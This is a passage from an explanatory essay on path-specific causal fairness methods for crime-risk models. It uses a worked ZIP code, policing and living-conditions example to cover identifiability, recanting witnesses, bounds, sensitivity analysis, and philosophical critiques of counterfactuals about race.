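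Leaving out the ZIP code as well doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose half the residents are Black, and U_Z and U_C have variances of 1 and 0.5. Refitting the model with C as its only input would raise C's weight from 2 to 3, because bad living conditions would now also indicate heavy policing. The test concerns what would happen if someone intervened on policing, so it can't detect when a model infers policing from other variables.

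Kilbertus and colleagues also warn about a common shortcut, in which developers regress an input on the proxy and use only the residual. This can remove the wrong amount. Suppose the proxy is ZIP code (Z), and race (A) also affects living conditions (C) directly, so that C = 0.5Z + A + U_C. The true effect of Z on C is 0.5, but with the same variances the regression coefficient would be 0.75, because it also includes some of the direct effect of race. Taking the residual would therefore subtract too much.

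Resolving variables raise a similar difficulty. If an input reflects both accepted and rejected influences of race, a model that doesn't use race generally can't remove the rejected part without losing the accepted part. In the linear case, a model that uses race can include a term that cancels only the rejected part. So the sceptic may need to include race as an input to limit its influence.

### Correcting each affected variable

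Chiappa and Gillam correct a person's data before making the prediction. They estimate the background terms, recompute the affected variables with race changed along the unfair routes, and put the new values into the model. The score of 6 was calculated this way. In a linear model, subtracting the unfair effect from the original prediction gives the same answer, 8 − 2 = 6.

"Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness" mainly criticises the other two methods for discarding too much information. Policing intensity near someone's home is only partly due to race. A neighbourhood might also have extra patrols because of a football stadium, and those patrols may help predict arrests. Leaving out policing removes the effects of both the stadium and race, while the correction removes only the effect of race.

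The table compares the three approaches when only the policing route is unfair, with each score written in terms of race and the background terms. The comparison assumes that the background terms average zero and that the weights on the living conditions route stay the same, and it omits any constant added to everyone's score.

| Approach | What remains of the score | This person's score |
|---|---|---|
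| No correction | 4A + 2U_Z + U_P + 2U_C | 8 |
| Correct the policing variable | 2A + 2U_Z + U_P + 2U_C | 6 |
| Leave out policing and the ZIP code | 2A + U_Z + 2U_C | 4 |
| Constrain training, then average out Z, P and C | 2A | 2 |

In this example, averaging out the mediators gives every Black resident a 2 and every white resident a 0, so a method intended to limit racial discrimination scores people by race alone. A real model would also use age and other variables that race doesn't affect, and some ways of estimating the effect let the developer keep more information. But two people of the same race and age could still get the same score despite living in very different places.

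In their worked example, Chiappa and Gillam set race to a reference value on the unfair arrows that leave it, then recompute everything downstream. This correction needs care in the ZIP code graph, where only one arrow leaves race and both routes pass through it. Correcting Z would therefore change both policing and living conditions, which gives a score of 4. To get 6, the analyst has to use the corrected Z for policing and the original Z for living conditions.

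The choice of reference value can also matter. If the reference is white, the correction lowers Black residents' scores by 2 and leaves white residents' scores unchanged. If the reference is Black, it raises white residents' scores by 2 instead. The gaps between people are the same either way, but more people would be above a fixed cutoff for high risk if the reference is Black.

A more serious weakness is that the correction depends on the equations being right. Suppose race affects where older people live more than where younger people live, but the model assumes the effect is the same at every age. The additional effect will end up in the estimated U_Z, which the method treats as unrelated to race, so some of the unfair influence will remain. To reduce this problem, Chiappa and Gillam estimate the hidden terms with neural networks and penalize differences in the terms' distributions between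 groups during training.

One test of the method used Berkeley admissions data altered to add direct discrimination against women. A model that used only the fair route, choice of department, was right 67.9% of the time, and one that also used the discriminatory direct effect was right 71.6% of the time. The corrected predictions were right 67.1% of the time, less than a percentage point below the first model.

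On the income dataset, the results depended on how long they trained the model:

| Training steps | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 82.9% | 81.7% |
| 8,000 | 82.9% | 80.2% |
| 15,000 | 82.7% | 79.4% |
| 20,000 | 80.6% | 74.0% |

The penalty began only after 5,000 steps, so in the first row the hidden term for marital status still differed a good deal between men and women. By 15,000 steps most of that difference had gone, and accuracy after correction was still about 7 points higher than Nabi and Shpitser's 72%. After 20,000 steps, most of this accuracy advantage had disappeared. A developer would have to decide when to stop, and the most accurate version in the table also has the least protection against unfairness in the hidden terms.

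### A general definition and a newer method

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, wrote a definition that covers most of the earlier ones. It has two settings: the pathways π, and a set of known facts o about the person or group. The effect is:

P(Ŷ(a′ along π, a elsewhere) = y | O = o) − P(Ŷ(a) = y | O = o)

A prediction is fair if this effect is zero, or within a tolerance that the user chooses. With every pathway and no facts, it is the total effect of race on the whole population. With every pathway and all the facts about one person, it corresponds to full counterfactual fairness. With only the policing route and all the facts about one person, it gives the comparison between 8 and 6 in the worked example. Wu and colleagues also show how to calculate upper and lower bounds on the effect when the data don't determine it.

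The methods so far mainly focus on removing unfair influence. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) also requires the model to preserve the acceptable influence at its original strength. It expresses both requirements as derivatives, which measure how much the prediction changes when an input changes slightly. In the ZIP code example, the derivative with respect to policing should be 0, and the derivative with respect to living conditions should stay at 2.

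The second requirement is meant to stop other variables from standing in for the protected attribute. In one of the researchers' simulations, the outcome fell by 1 for each unit of the protected attribute and rose by 1 for each unit of two other variables correlated with it. When they blocked only the direct effect of the protected attribute, the weights on the other two variables fell by about 0.5 each, which compensated for the missing information. In the ZIP code example, the same process raised the weight on living conditions from 2 to 3. A rule that holds this weight at 2 would prevent that.

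Their algorithm, called fair tuning, first trains an ordinary neural network and then adjusts it. The adjustment penalises departures from the original predictions, any remaining influence along the forbidden pathways, and any change in influence along the allowed ones. The developer chooses how heavily to weight the last two penalties.

Sometimes no model can satisfy both requirements. If the score were P × C, a one-unit rise in C would increase the score by P, so a model couldn't preserve that effect and also ignore policing. Edström and colleagues prove that, for direct effects on the outcome, the two requirements are compatible only if the strength of the allowed influence doesn't depend on the forbidden variable. They call this a strong assumption in practice. When it fails, the developer has to compromise between removing unfair influence and preserving fair influence.

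The method was designed for continuous protected attributes such as age. For discrete features, which would include race, its developers recommend comparing one category with another instead of using derivatives.

### When the model sees only the ZIP code

The worked example assumed that the score used separate measures of policing and living conditions. Many crime models have neither. Suppose the model sees only the ZIP code, and the background terms U_P and U_C average zero in every area. Substituting the equations for P and C into the score gives:

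prediction = Z + 2 × 0.5Z = 2Z

The slope is 2. Half of it comes from policing and half from living conditions, but nothing in the number 2 separates them. Other cities could have the same slope for quite different reasons:

| City | Part of slope from policing | Part of slope from living conditions | Prediction when Z = 3 | Prediction with the policing route blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
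| All policing | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| All living conditions | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

In each city, the model would predict 6 for this Black resident. We block the policing route by using Z = 1 for the policing part of the slope and Z = 3 for the rest, so the fair prediction could be anything from 2 to 6, depending on the size of the policing part. An analyst who has only ZIP codes and predictions can't tell which value is right.

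The unfair route and the acceptable route share the arrow from race to ZIP code and divide only afterwards. A verdict on "the ZIP code" as a whole is therefore too coarse. Kilbertus and colleagues' labels show this clearly when a developer applies them to the ZIP code in the original model, which also has measures of P and C. If the ZIP code is a resolving variable, every pathway from race passes through it and the score stays at 8. If it's a proxy, the model has to cancel its entire influence:

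P + 2C − 2Z = U_P + 2U_C = 2

This is lower than the 4 from blocking race along both routes, because it also removes the part of the ZIP code that race doesn't explain. Someone who objects only to the policing route would want 6, which neither label can produce. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes the approach as "bundling" the pathways that pass through a labelled variable.

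Wu and colleagues' definition allows any set of pathways, but one special case they list has the same limitation. It blocks every pathway through "redlining attributes", which are features that a decision-maker can't legally justify using. If ZIP code is one of them, both the route through living conditions and the route through policing are blocked.

An analyst can also leave the ZIP code out of the list of pathways. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) divides the racial gap in mortgage denials in New York in 2022 into several pathways. Of the total effect of 7.9 percentage points, it attributes 2.4 points to applicants' debts relative to income, 1.6 to credit scores, 1.4 to income, 0.7 to the size of the loan relative to the value of the property, and 1.9 to a direct effect of race. Black applicants lived in areas where the minority share was 30.5 points higher, but the analysis treats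 segregation as a background condition that exists before race has its effects, so it doesn't estimate a separate effect through neighbourhood for readers to judge.

Someone applying the method to the crime model has to judge the two arrows that leave the ZIP code, Z → P (policing) and Z → C (living conditions). If they reject the first and accept the second, they can calculate the score of 6, but only with separate information about each.

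## Can the data separate one pathway from another?

Separate measures of policing and living conditions are more useful than ZIP codes alone, but they may still not be enough to determine how much of the effect of race goes through each pathway. The effect through a pathway is identified if it can be worked out from the available data and the stated assumptions. If two causal models fit the data equally well but give different answers, the effect is not identified, and more data of the same kind won't help.

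*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example based on the Berkeley admissions case. In one model, the university ignores sex, but men apply more often to the department that admits more people. In another, the university ignores the department and favours men. Both models produce a 14-point gap in admission rates, so the gap alone can't show which is true. The university can easily resolve this by looking up where each person applied. The ZIP code problem is harder because it can remain even when the analyst has measured every variable in the graph.

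### The recanting witness

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when this happens. Suppose an analyst wants the effect of race along some chosen pathways only. A variable is a recanting witness if:

- a chosen pathway leads from race to the variable,
- a chosen pathway leads on from the variable to the outcome, and
- another pathway from the variable to the outcome is not among the chosen ones.

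The variable is called a "recanting witness" because, like a witness in court who changes their story, it must take the value it would have for one race along one route and the value it would have for another race along the other. When the chosen pathway runs through policing, the ZIP code meets all three conditions for a recanting witness.

Their example concerns AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers, and both medicines may affect survival. Researchers can't exclude only the effect that runs through antibiotics, because pneumonia also affects survival directly. They can exclude the effect that runs through painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

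Avin and his co-authors proved that when there is a recanting witness, the effect cannot be identified, even from the results of every possible experiment. The effect is identified when there is no recanting witness and no unmeasured common cause. They also showed that every identified path-specific effect is equivalent to one that changes race only along some of the arrows that leave race. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) expresses this restriction as a rule that each of those arrows can carry only one value.

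In the ZIP code graph, only one arrow leaves race, so without further assumptions an analyst can identify the effect of race along both routes together, but not along either one alone.

An arrow directly from race to arrest would represent officers treating neighbours of different races differently. An analyst could isolate this arrow's effect because it would leave race separately from the other pathways. This discrimination is therefore easier to measure than the effect of sending more officers to a whole neighbourhood.

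### An example with two types of ZIP code

Suppose a city has two types of ZIP code, 0 and 1. Type 1 areas are home to 60% of Black residents and 30% of white residents. Policing (P) is heavy (1) or light (0), and living conditions (C) are bad (1) or good (0). Each matches the ZIP code's type with probability 0.9, independently of the other. Police record an arrest only when policing is heavy and conditions are bad. Assume there are no hidden common causes, so 60% of residents would live in type 1 areas if everyone were Black, and 30% would if everyone were white.

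The chance of an arrest is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in a type 1 area and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 in a type 0 area. The average is therefore 0.25 for white residents and 0.49 for Black residents. (These rates are absurdly high, but they keep the arithmetic simple.)

Now take white as the baseline and change race along the policing route only. Let Z₁ be the type of area where a person would live if Black, and Z₀ the type if white. Policing follows Z₁ and conditions follow Z₀, so the average chance of an arrest is:

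E[(0.1 + 0.8Z₁)(0.1 + 0.8Z₀)] = 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.6 + 0.08 × 0.3 + 0.64J = 0.082 + 0.64J

J is the share of people who would live in a type 1 area whether they were Black or white. We can't determine J from any data, because we only see where each person lives given their actual race. J can't be more than 0.3, because only 30% would live in a type 1 area if white, and it could be as low as 0. The average is therefore between 0.082 and 0.274. Subtracting the baseline of 0.25 gives an effect between −0.168 and 0.024.

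These three cities would produce identical data on race, ZIP codes, policing, conditions and arrests:

| City | Type 1 either way (J) | Type 1 only if Black | Type 1 only if white | Type 0 either way | Effect through policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 30% | 0% | 40% | +0.024 |
| Second | 18% | 42% | 12% | 28% | −0.053 |
| Third | 0% | 60% | 30% | 10% | −0.168 |

The policing route can lower arrests even though heavier policing never prevents one in this example. This is possible because an arrest requires both heavy policing and bad conditions. In the third city, everyone who would live in a type 1 area if white would live in a type 0 area if Black. Changing race along the policing route gives most of these people light policing but leaves them with bad conditions, while the heavy policing goes mainly to people whose conditions are good.

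The choice of baseline also matters. Changing only Black residents' policing to what it would be if they were white gives the same average, 0.082 + 0.64J, but the comparison is now with the Black residents' baseline of 0.49. Arrests fall by between 0.216 and 0.408. The analyst would know that blocking the policing route lowers the average, but the largest possible reduction is almost twice the smallest.

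### Why additive equations avoid the problem

Avin and his co-authors mention that linear models can avoid the problem. The example of a Black resident with a score of 8 used a linear model, and two features of its equations helped to avoid it.

If the score adds the two routes together, as P + 2C does, its average depends only on the average of each part, not on J. In the city above, average policing is 0.58 if everyone lives where they would live if they were Black, and 0.34 if everyone lives where they would live if they were white. The effect on an additive score would therefore be 0.24 whatever the value of J.

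The other assumption was the equation Z = 2A + U_Z, under which changing race would shift everyone's Z by exactly 2. We can then use a person's actual Z to calculate what it would have been if their race were different, which is why the example still had an answer when the score was P × C. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* that either kind of assumption is enough to identify the average effect. With only two types of ZIP code, however, the shift can be equal only if changing race would change everyone's type or no one's.

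Neither assumption suits arrests very well. An arrest normally requires both an offence and an officer who finds out about it, so arrests are closer to a product of the two than a sum. In the invented city of North, East and South, arrests were the number of offences multiplied by the share leading to arrest. An analyst with good measures of policing and conditions can check for such an interaction. The assumption of an equal shift is harder to check. It implies that Z varies by the same amount within each racial group, but that could also be true if changing race would shift Z by different amounts for different people.

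Developers can't control how arrests happen, but they can choose the form of the prediction. The average effect along each pathway is identifiable if the prediction comes from a simple points system that adds points for policing and for neighborhood conditions, but usually not if it comes from a random forest, which lets inputs interact.

Even the points system may fail the individual test. The chance that a Black resident of a type 1 area would also have lived in a type 1 area if white is J/0.6, which could be anything from 0 to 50%. The data therefore don't determine how much policing to remove from that person's score. Wu and colleagues list this problem separately from the recanting witness, and it also affects full counterfactual fairness.

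### Causes that nobody measured

The example assumed that there were no hidden common causes. Real neighbourhoods have many. Suppose that nightlife (N) attracts both patrols and fights, but the analyst has no data on it:

P = N + U

Y = P + 3N

If N and U are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, regressing arrests on patrols gives a slope of 1 + 3 × ½ = 2.5, although the true effect of patrols is 1. If race accounts for a 2-unit difference in patrols, a correction for the policing route should remove 2 points, but one based on the regression slope would remove 5.

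Chiappa and Gillam accept that regression can't recover the effect when a common cause is unobserved. They suggest that a developer could instead include the hidden cause in the model and learn its distribution by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. That can work if the developer has assumed the right kind of model. But Wu and colleagues point out that maximum likelihood gives no way to choose between causal models that fit the data equally well.

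Chiappa and Gillam ran experiments on the same income dataset as Nabi and Shpitser. According to Fawkes and colleagues, this dataset fails a condition for identifying the effects in those experiments. The accuracy figures still measure how well the models predicted income, but the models may not have removed the right amount of unfair influence.

Some newer methods use measured stand-ins for a hidden cause, as the number of bar licences might stand in for nightlife. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) does this when there is both a recanting witness and general unmeasured confounding. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) deals with an unmeasured witness. Both isolate a route that bypasses the witness, so they might help measure discrimination between neighbours, but they don't separate two routes that pass through the ZIP code.

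### Offences that nobody recorded

People who accept the pathway through living conditions usually do so because they think it reflects real offences. But crime data record arrests rather than offences, and an analysis of arrests can be wrong even when the causal graph is correct.

Suppose that 20% of people in each of two areas offend regularly. In a given year, police arrest 40% of the offenders in the heavily policed area and 20% in the other, and they never arrest anyone else. A model has to assess people with no arrest last year:

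| Area | Chance of being an offender | Chance of arrest next year |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| Lightly policed | 16.7% | 3.3% |

The person in the heavily policed area is more likely to be arrested but less likely to be an offender, because a year without arrest is stronger evidence of innocence where police catch more offenders. A model trained on arrests would rank these two people correctly by risk of arrest but wrongly by risk of offending.

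In the simulations in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023), adding neighbourhood to a model always made it better at predicting arrests but sometimes worse at predicting criminal behaviour. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024), which discusses the same example, says that predictions of behaviour get worse when the correlation between neighbourhood and behaviour is small. If living conditions strongly affect offending, knowing the neighbourhood can still improve those predictions.

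Arrest figures alone can't distinguish a place like East, with more policing, from a place like South, with more offences. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) tries to estimate offences by dividing arrests by an arrest rate. It estimates this rate for each crime and group from national surveys of crime victims and of drug use, then applies the rates to people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas.

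The results are sensitive to the estimated rate. If an analyst assumes that 10% of offences lead to arrest, 20 arrests imply 200 offences, but if the true rate is 12.5%, there were only 160. A more basic problem is that national rates for each racial group don't vary by ZIP code, so an analyst can't use them to tell which neighbourhoods are like East and which are like South.

Racial bias in arrest data may be smaller for violent crime. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) says that the higher risk of arrest for minorities is clearest for crimes that police go looking for, such as drug and traffic offences. Some earlier research concluded that arrests for violence were a nearly unbiased measure of offending by race, but the paper treats the question as open.

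### Disagreement over the graph

Analysts may also disagree about which arrows to draw. If poverty leads to crime and crime brings more patrols, there should be an arrow from living conditions to policing. If residents lose their jobs because of frequent arrests, the arrow should run the other way. Heavy policing and bad conditions would occur together in either case, so a correlation between them doesn't show which arrow is right. The first arrow also creates a new pathway, from race to ZIP code to conditions to policing to arrest, and somebody has to decide whether that pathway is fair.

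Causal discovery algorithms infer the arrows in a causal graph from patterns in the data. In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on records of 299 heart failure patients, with gender as the protected attribute and death as the outcome. They compared the results with a graph of 27 connections based on the medical literature and one expert's advice. The algorithms found between 6 and 10 of those connections.

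The researchers then estimated the effects of gender under the expert's graph and under one algorithm's graph. The direct effect changed from −6.9% to +3.2%, and the indirect effect changed from −4.5% to +5.0%. These reversals could easily be noise, because the standard deviations under the expert's graph were above 39 points.

The change in the variables' roles is more worrying. In the expert's graph, the medical measurements and conditions were mediators, so their influence counted as an effect of gender. In the algorithm's graph, only ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, remained a mediator. The others became confounders, which are associated with gender but not caused by it. Auditors using different graphs would therefore examine different pathways.

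This was one small medical dataset, and the expert's graph was doubtful because it contained loops, which these methods don't allow. Crime databases are usually much larger, which would reduce the noise, but more data alone can't show which way an arrow points if both directions fit the data equally well.

### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

An analyst who can't identify an effect can still report the range of values consistent with the data. In the two-type city, the effect of changing policing alone from the white baseline is between −0.168 and 0.024. The effect could be negative or positive, but the change would produce at most a tenth of the total racial gap in arrests, which is 0.24.

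Wu and colleagues have a general method for finding such ranges. It sorts people into types by how each variable would respond to its causes, as the table of three cities did for ZIP codes. A computer then searches the mixtures of types that fit the data for those that give the smallest and largest effects. No method can give a narrower range without further assumptions.

With two races and two types of ZIP code, there are four types of people. Philadelphia's Model C had 31 location categories, which would give 31² = 961 types. The number grows much faster for variables with several causes. But Wu and colleagues note that when the recanting witness is the only problem, only the witness needs this treatment.

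The range is more useful in some cases than in others. In one test on artificial data, the true effect was 0.179, and the method narrowed it to between 0.177 and 0.184. An earlier method had given −0.261 to 0.266. In another test, which involved a hidden common cause and concerned people with particular characteristics, all four ranges were exactly 1 wide; one was −0.455 to 0.545. The data therefore did not rule out any value of the altered probability from 0 to 1.

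They also estimated the effect along all pathways for eight groups in the income dataset, and counted an effect between -0.1 and 0.1 as fair. Four groups were definitely outside this range, one was definitely within it, and the other three could have been either.

Information about other characteristics can narrow a range. Suppose that half of each racial group in the two-type city is young, and that 90% of young people would live in a type 1 area if Black and 60% if white, compared with 30% and 0% of older people. The overall percentages are still 60% and 30%, but now at least half of young people would live in a type 1 area whichever race they were, and no older people would. J is therefore between 0.25 and 0.3, and the effect is between −0.008 and 0.024. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, prove a similar result for the share of people harmed along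 a pathway, showing that calculating the range within each group and then averaging never widens it. Their method still gives only a range, because the share depends on both versions of each person's outcome.

Sensitivity analysis instead measures how far an assumption would have to fail before the conclusion changed. In the original city, the effect of policing is positive only if J is above 0.2625, which means that more than 87.5% of the people who would live in a type 1 area if white would also live in one if Black. If being Black never kept anyone out of a heavily policed area, the figure would be 100% and the effect would be exactly 0.024. That assumption is a plausible approximation in a segregated city, but there would be exceptions. For example, some white residents of a gentrifying district might not have moved there if they had been Black.

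The same approach works for hidden common causes. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes work from 2010 that stated the conditions for identifying direct and indirect effects and gave a way to examine what happens when those conditions fail. In the nightlife example, an analyst could report how strongly an unmeasured cause would have to affect arrests to explain the whole apparent effect of patrols. Residents and officials could then judge whether a cause that strong was likely.

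### Substituting a random ZIP code

In 2023 the statistician Iván Díaz proposed measuring a different quantity that the data can identify. It doesn't require knowing where the same person would live both if Black and if white. One pathway uses the person's own ZIP code, and the other uses a "recanting twin", a ZIP code drawn at random from those that people of the relevant race would have.

In the two-type city, the policing and conditions routes then become independent. The average chance of arrest is 0.58 × 0.34 ≈ 0.197 with policing changed and 0.34 × 0.34 ≈ 0.116 without. The effect is +0.082, well outside the possible range of −0.168 to 0.024. The substitute differs so much because random draws break the link between policing and conditions even in the baseline, where real residents experience both in the same place.

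The substitute is zero if the route has no effect on anyone, and it has the right sign if the route affects everyone in the same direction. Le and colleagues simulated settings where the route affects people in different directions, and the substitute had the wrong sign in 5 to 43% of them, depending on the scenario. Errors depended strongly on the correlation between the two versions of the witness. This correlation plays the same role as J and is also impossible to observe. The simulated settings didn't represent any real policy, so we shouldn't expect the same error rates in crime data.

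### Grouping the variables

Plečko and Bareinboim avoid the recanting witness by asking for less detail. Their "standard fairness model" sorts all variables into four groups: the protected attribute, the outcome, mediators that the attribute may affect, and confounders that it doesn't affect. An analyst doesn't have to draw any arrows inside a group. If there are no hidden common causes between groups, the data identify three effects:

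- the direct effect of race,
- the indirect effect through all the mediators together, and
- the spurious effect, which comes from the confounders.

This works because the analyst gives all the mediators values that belong to the same race. In the two-type city, ZIP code, policing and living conditions would all be mediators. The whole 24-point gap in arrests would be an indirect effect, and the direct effect would be zero. That is correct, but it doesn't help someone who objects to the route through policing and accepts the one through living conditions.

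Plečko and Bareinboim apply the model to COMPAS, the risk tool used in Broward County. The confounders are age and gender, and the mediators are juvenile offences, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. A longer record would contribute to the same indirect effect whether it was due to heavier patrols or more offending.

The analyst still has to decide which group each variable belongs to. When *Causal Fairness Analysis* defines confounders, it gives ZIP code as an example, which would mean that race doesn't affect where people live. The history of housing segregation suggests otherwise, although someone might argue that a child's race and first address both come from the parents. In the two-type city, the choice changes the entire result:

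| Group that contains the ZIP code | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mediators | 24 points | 0 points |
| Confounders | 0 points | 24 points |

The indirect effect is zero in the second row because Black and white residents of the same type of area experience the same policing and conditions. An official who planned to remove only the indirect effect would therefore change nothing.

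In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024), the same two researchers acknowledge that the model's assumptions may be a limitation and suggest using bounds to relax them. Even when an effect can be identified, the estimate may be inaccurate. In *A Pipeline for Enabling Path-Specific Causal Fairness in Observational Health Data*, Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026) used the four groups to avoid drawing a detailed graph of each patient's medical record. Their estimates of direct and indirect effects still had large errors in tests on artificial data with at least 500 features, so they looked for ways to reduce the number of features before estimating the effects.

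*PopResume* (2026), which tests AI systems that screen job applicants, tries to separate some of the pathways by dividing the mediators into job-related qualifications and "redlining" variables that reveal demographic information. The effect of one set can depend on whether the analyst changes it before or after the other, so the method averages the effects from the two orders.

In the two-type city, this averaging has the advantage that its result doesn't depend on J. Changing policing before conditions adds between −0.168 and 0.024 to the arrest rate, and changing it after conditions adds between 0.216 and 0.408. A higher J raises the first figure by exactly as much as it lowers the second, so their average is always 0.12. The averaging therefore assigns half of the 24-point gap to policing and half to conditions.

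The equal split is partly a convention, because most of the gap arises only when policing and conditions change together. The split also describes the average resident, so we can't use it to tell whether a particular person's score would have been the same with the policing route blocked. J is certain to cancel only when there are two types of ZIP code. With three or more, the average usually depends on where the same people would have lived if their race had been different.

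## Does it make sense to ask what would happen if someone's race were different?

Path-specific methods change a person's race from 1 to 0 and assume that the rest of the causal model still holds. Some critics think this makes little sense, because an analyst can't change race while keeping the rest of the world the same. They argue that many of the supposed effects of race are part of what race is. If that includes living in a segregated neighbourhood, the arrow from race to ZIP code is a mistake that more data can't correct.

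### Changing race and nothing else

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) criticises the common practice of testing for discrimination by asking whether a decision would have been different if only the person's race had been different. The title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Eddie Murphy, who is Black, uses make-up to pass as white in New York. A shop gives him a free newspaper, and a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral.

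The make-up changes only how Murphy looks. If he had been white all his life, his upbringing and much else about him would probably have been different. Kohler-Hausmann uses the philosopher David Lewis's term "backtracking" for suppositions about the present that require a different past. For example, if Hillary Clinton had taken office in January 2017 instead of Donald Trump, the campaign would also have gone differently, so we can't isolate the effect of her inauguration on Washington Metro ridership. Kohler-Hausmann thinks that supposing an adult's race were different also requires backtracking, because race has already shaped the person's medical care, education and housing.

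Counterfactual fairness largely avoids this version of the objection because it lets everything downstream of race change too. But the analyst still assumes that the causal model's equations would stay the same.

### Effects that may be part of the cause

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, challenge what they call modularity, the assumption that an analyst can change one mechanism in a causal model without altering the others. Path-specific effects depend on this assumption because the analyst treats each route separately.

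Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main analogy is religion. Suppose a causal graph has arrows from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass and to believing that the Pope is infallible. Modularity implies that every Catholic could start going to a Jewish temple on Saturdays instead, without changing what being Catholic means or its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is plainly wrong, because Mass and the Pope's authority are part of what Catholicism is. They call such relations constitutive. Unlike causal relations, in which the cause comes before the effect, constitutive relations hold at a single moment. For example, August doesn't cause summer in the northern hemisphere, and a water molecule that loses a hydrogen atom is no longer water.

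Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about sex. In the Berkeley admissions case, the usual graph treats choice of department as an effect of sex. They reply that if mostly men apply to study mathematics in a society, that pattern is part of what it means to be a man or a woman there.

To support this, they imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. This would be irrational and unkind, but not the same kind of wrong as sex discrimination. If society also steered them away from mathematics and into other careers, earlobe type would become a category that needed protection. They conclude that sex and race matter morally because of the social facts that causal diagrams show as their effects.

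The earlobe example is good evidence that the wrongness of discrimination depends on social facts. It is weaker evidence that those facts are part of the category, since they could instead be circumstances that make the category important. The question is still open. *Racial difference and difference-making*, a talk abstract by Hu (2026), describes a tension between defining race by social differences and the standard idea that a cause makes a difference when other things are equal.

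### What happens to the arrow from race to ZIP code?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann mainly use religion and sex as examples and don't discuss ZIP codes. But Kohler-Hausmann's earlier article lists housing segregation among the practices that created racial categories, along with slavery, colonisation and immigration law. If segregation partly constitutes race, an arrow from race to ZIP code treats part of what race is as an effect of race, much as an arrow from being Catholic to attending Mass treats part of being Catholic as an effect of it.

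Both routes in the ZIP code graph begin with this arrow, so neither carries an effect of race without it. The score of 6 in the worked example would be hard to interpret, because calculating it means assuming that the Black resident could have a white resident's ZIP code for the purpose of policing while race kept the meaning it has in a segregated city.

The distinction between direct and indirect effects would also lose much of its moral importance. In the city with two types of ZIP code, the direct effect was zero despite the large racial gap in arrests. Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020) cites a 2018 National Academy of Sciences report as a real example of this way of thinking. The report noted many studies of racial disparities in criminal justice, but said there was often little data on whether race influenced policing "in a causal sense". A direct effect excludes background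 disparities, such as those in housing, so it can be small even where the disparities are large.

The arrows that leave the ZIP code are not affected. More patrols can put more offences on record whatever race turns out to be.

The constitutive claim also only partly undermines the arrow from race to ZIP code, because it is about categories rather than individuals. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a Catholic who skips Mass is still a Catholic. In the same way, a Black resident of a mostly white suburb is still Black, so no particular address is part of anyone's race.

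The other is timing. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a person may be Catholic because their parents raised them that way, which is an ordinary causal explanation. Housing history has many similar events. A lender in 1940 might have classified a family as Black and refused it a mortgage, which affected where the children grew up. If A stands for how lenders, estate agents and neighbours classified a family at a given time, the arrow from A to a later address is defensible. But then changing A means changing the way many people treated a family, perhaps over several generations, which is much less definite than changing a 1 to a 0.

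### Which white counterpart?

Hu applies this criticism to fairness methods in two "Disparate Causes" essays. *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (Phenomenal World, 2019) discusses studies that send employers identical CVs under names such as Greg and Jamal. Hu argues that if race were only a surface trait, treating these applicants differently would be wrong only because it is irrational, and researchers could just as well compare Katie with Claire. Researchers choose Greg and Jamal because of what the names mean in a racially divided society.

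Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) turns to path-specific effects. Hu accepts that they reflect the social nature of race better than direct effects do, because they count obstacles that came before the decision. But the analyst has to describe the person's counterpart of another race, and there are several candidates. Jamal has a grade average of 3.7 at the mostly Black Pomona High School. His white counterpart could be:

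- a student at Pomona with the same 3.7,
- a student at Pomona with 3.9, adjusted for the racial gap in grades at that school, or
- a student at the mostly white Diamond Ranch High School with 3.82, adjusted for the national gap.

Hu argues that causal facts can't settle which counterpart is fair to Jamal, because each gap is as real as the others.

The same difficulty affects ZIP codes. The Black resident in the worked example had Z = 3 and a score of 8, and the analyst assumed that being white would have lowered Z by 2. Suppose that 2 is the racial gap within the city, and that other comparisons give other gaps:

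| Comparison used | Racial gap in Z | White counterpart's Z | Score with the policing route blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents of the city with the same income | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| All residents of the city | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| All residents of the country | 3 | 0 | 5 |

Causal reasoning can rule out some of these comparisons. If race affects income and income affects where people live, comparing residents with the same income leaves out part of the effect of race on ZIP code. The same goes for comparing students within one school. But the analyst still has to choose between the city and the country, and decide whether the counterpart has different parents or only a different race. Hu is right that the data don't determine these choices.

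Hu also doubts that the causal calculation adds much, because we'll judge our choice of pathways by whether the corrected decisions match our moral judgements, and choose different pathways if they don't. Hu would rather start by asking what outcomes a racially just procedure should produce.
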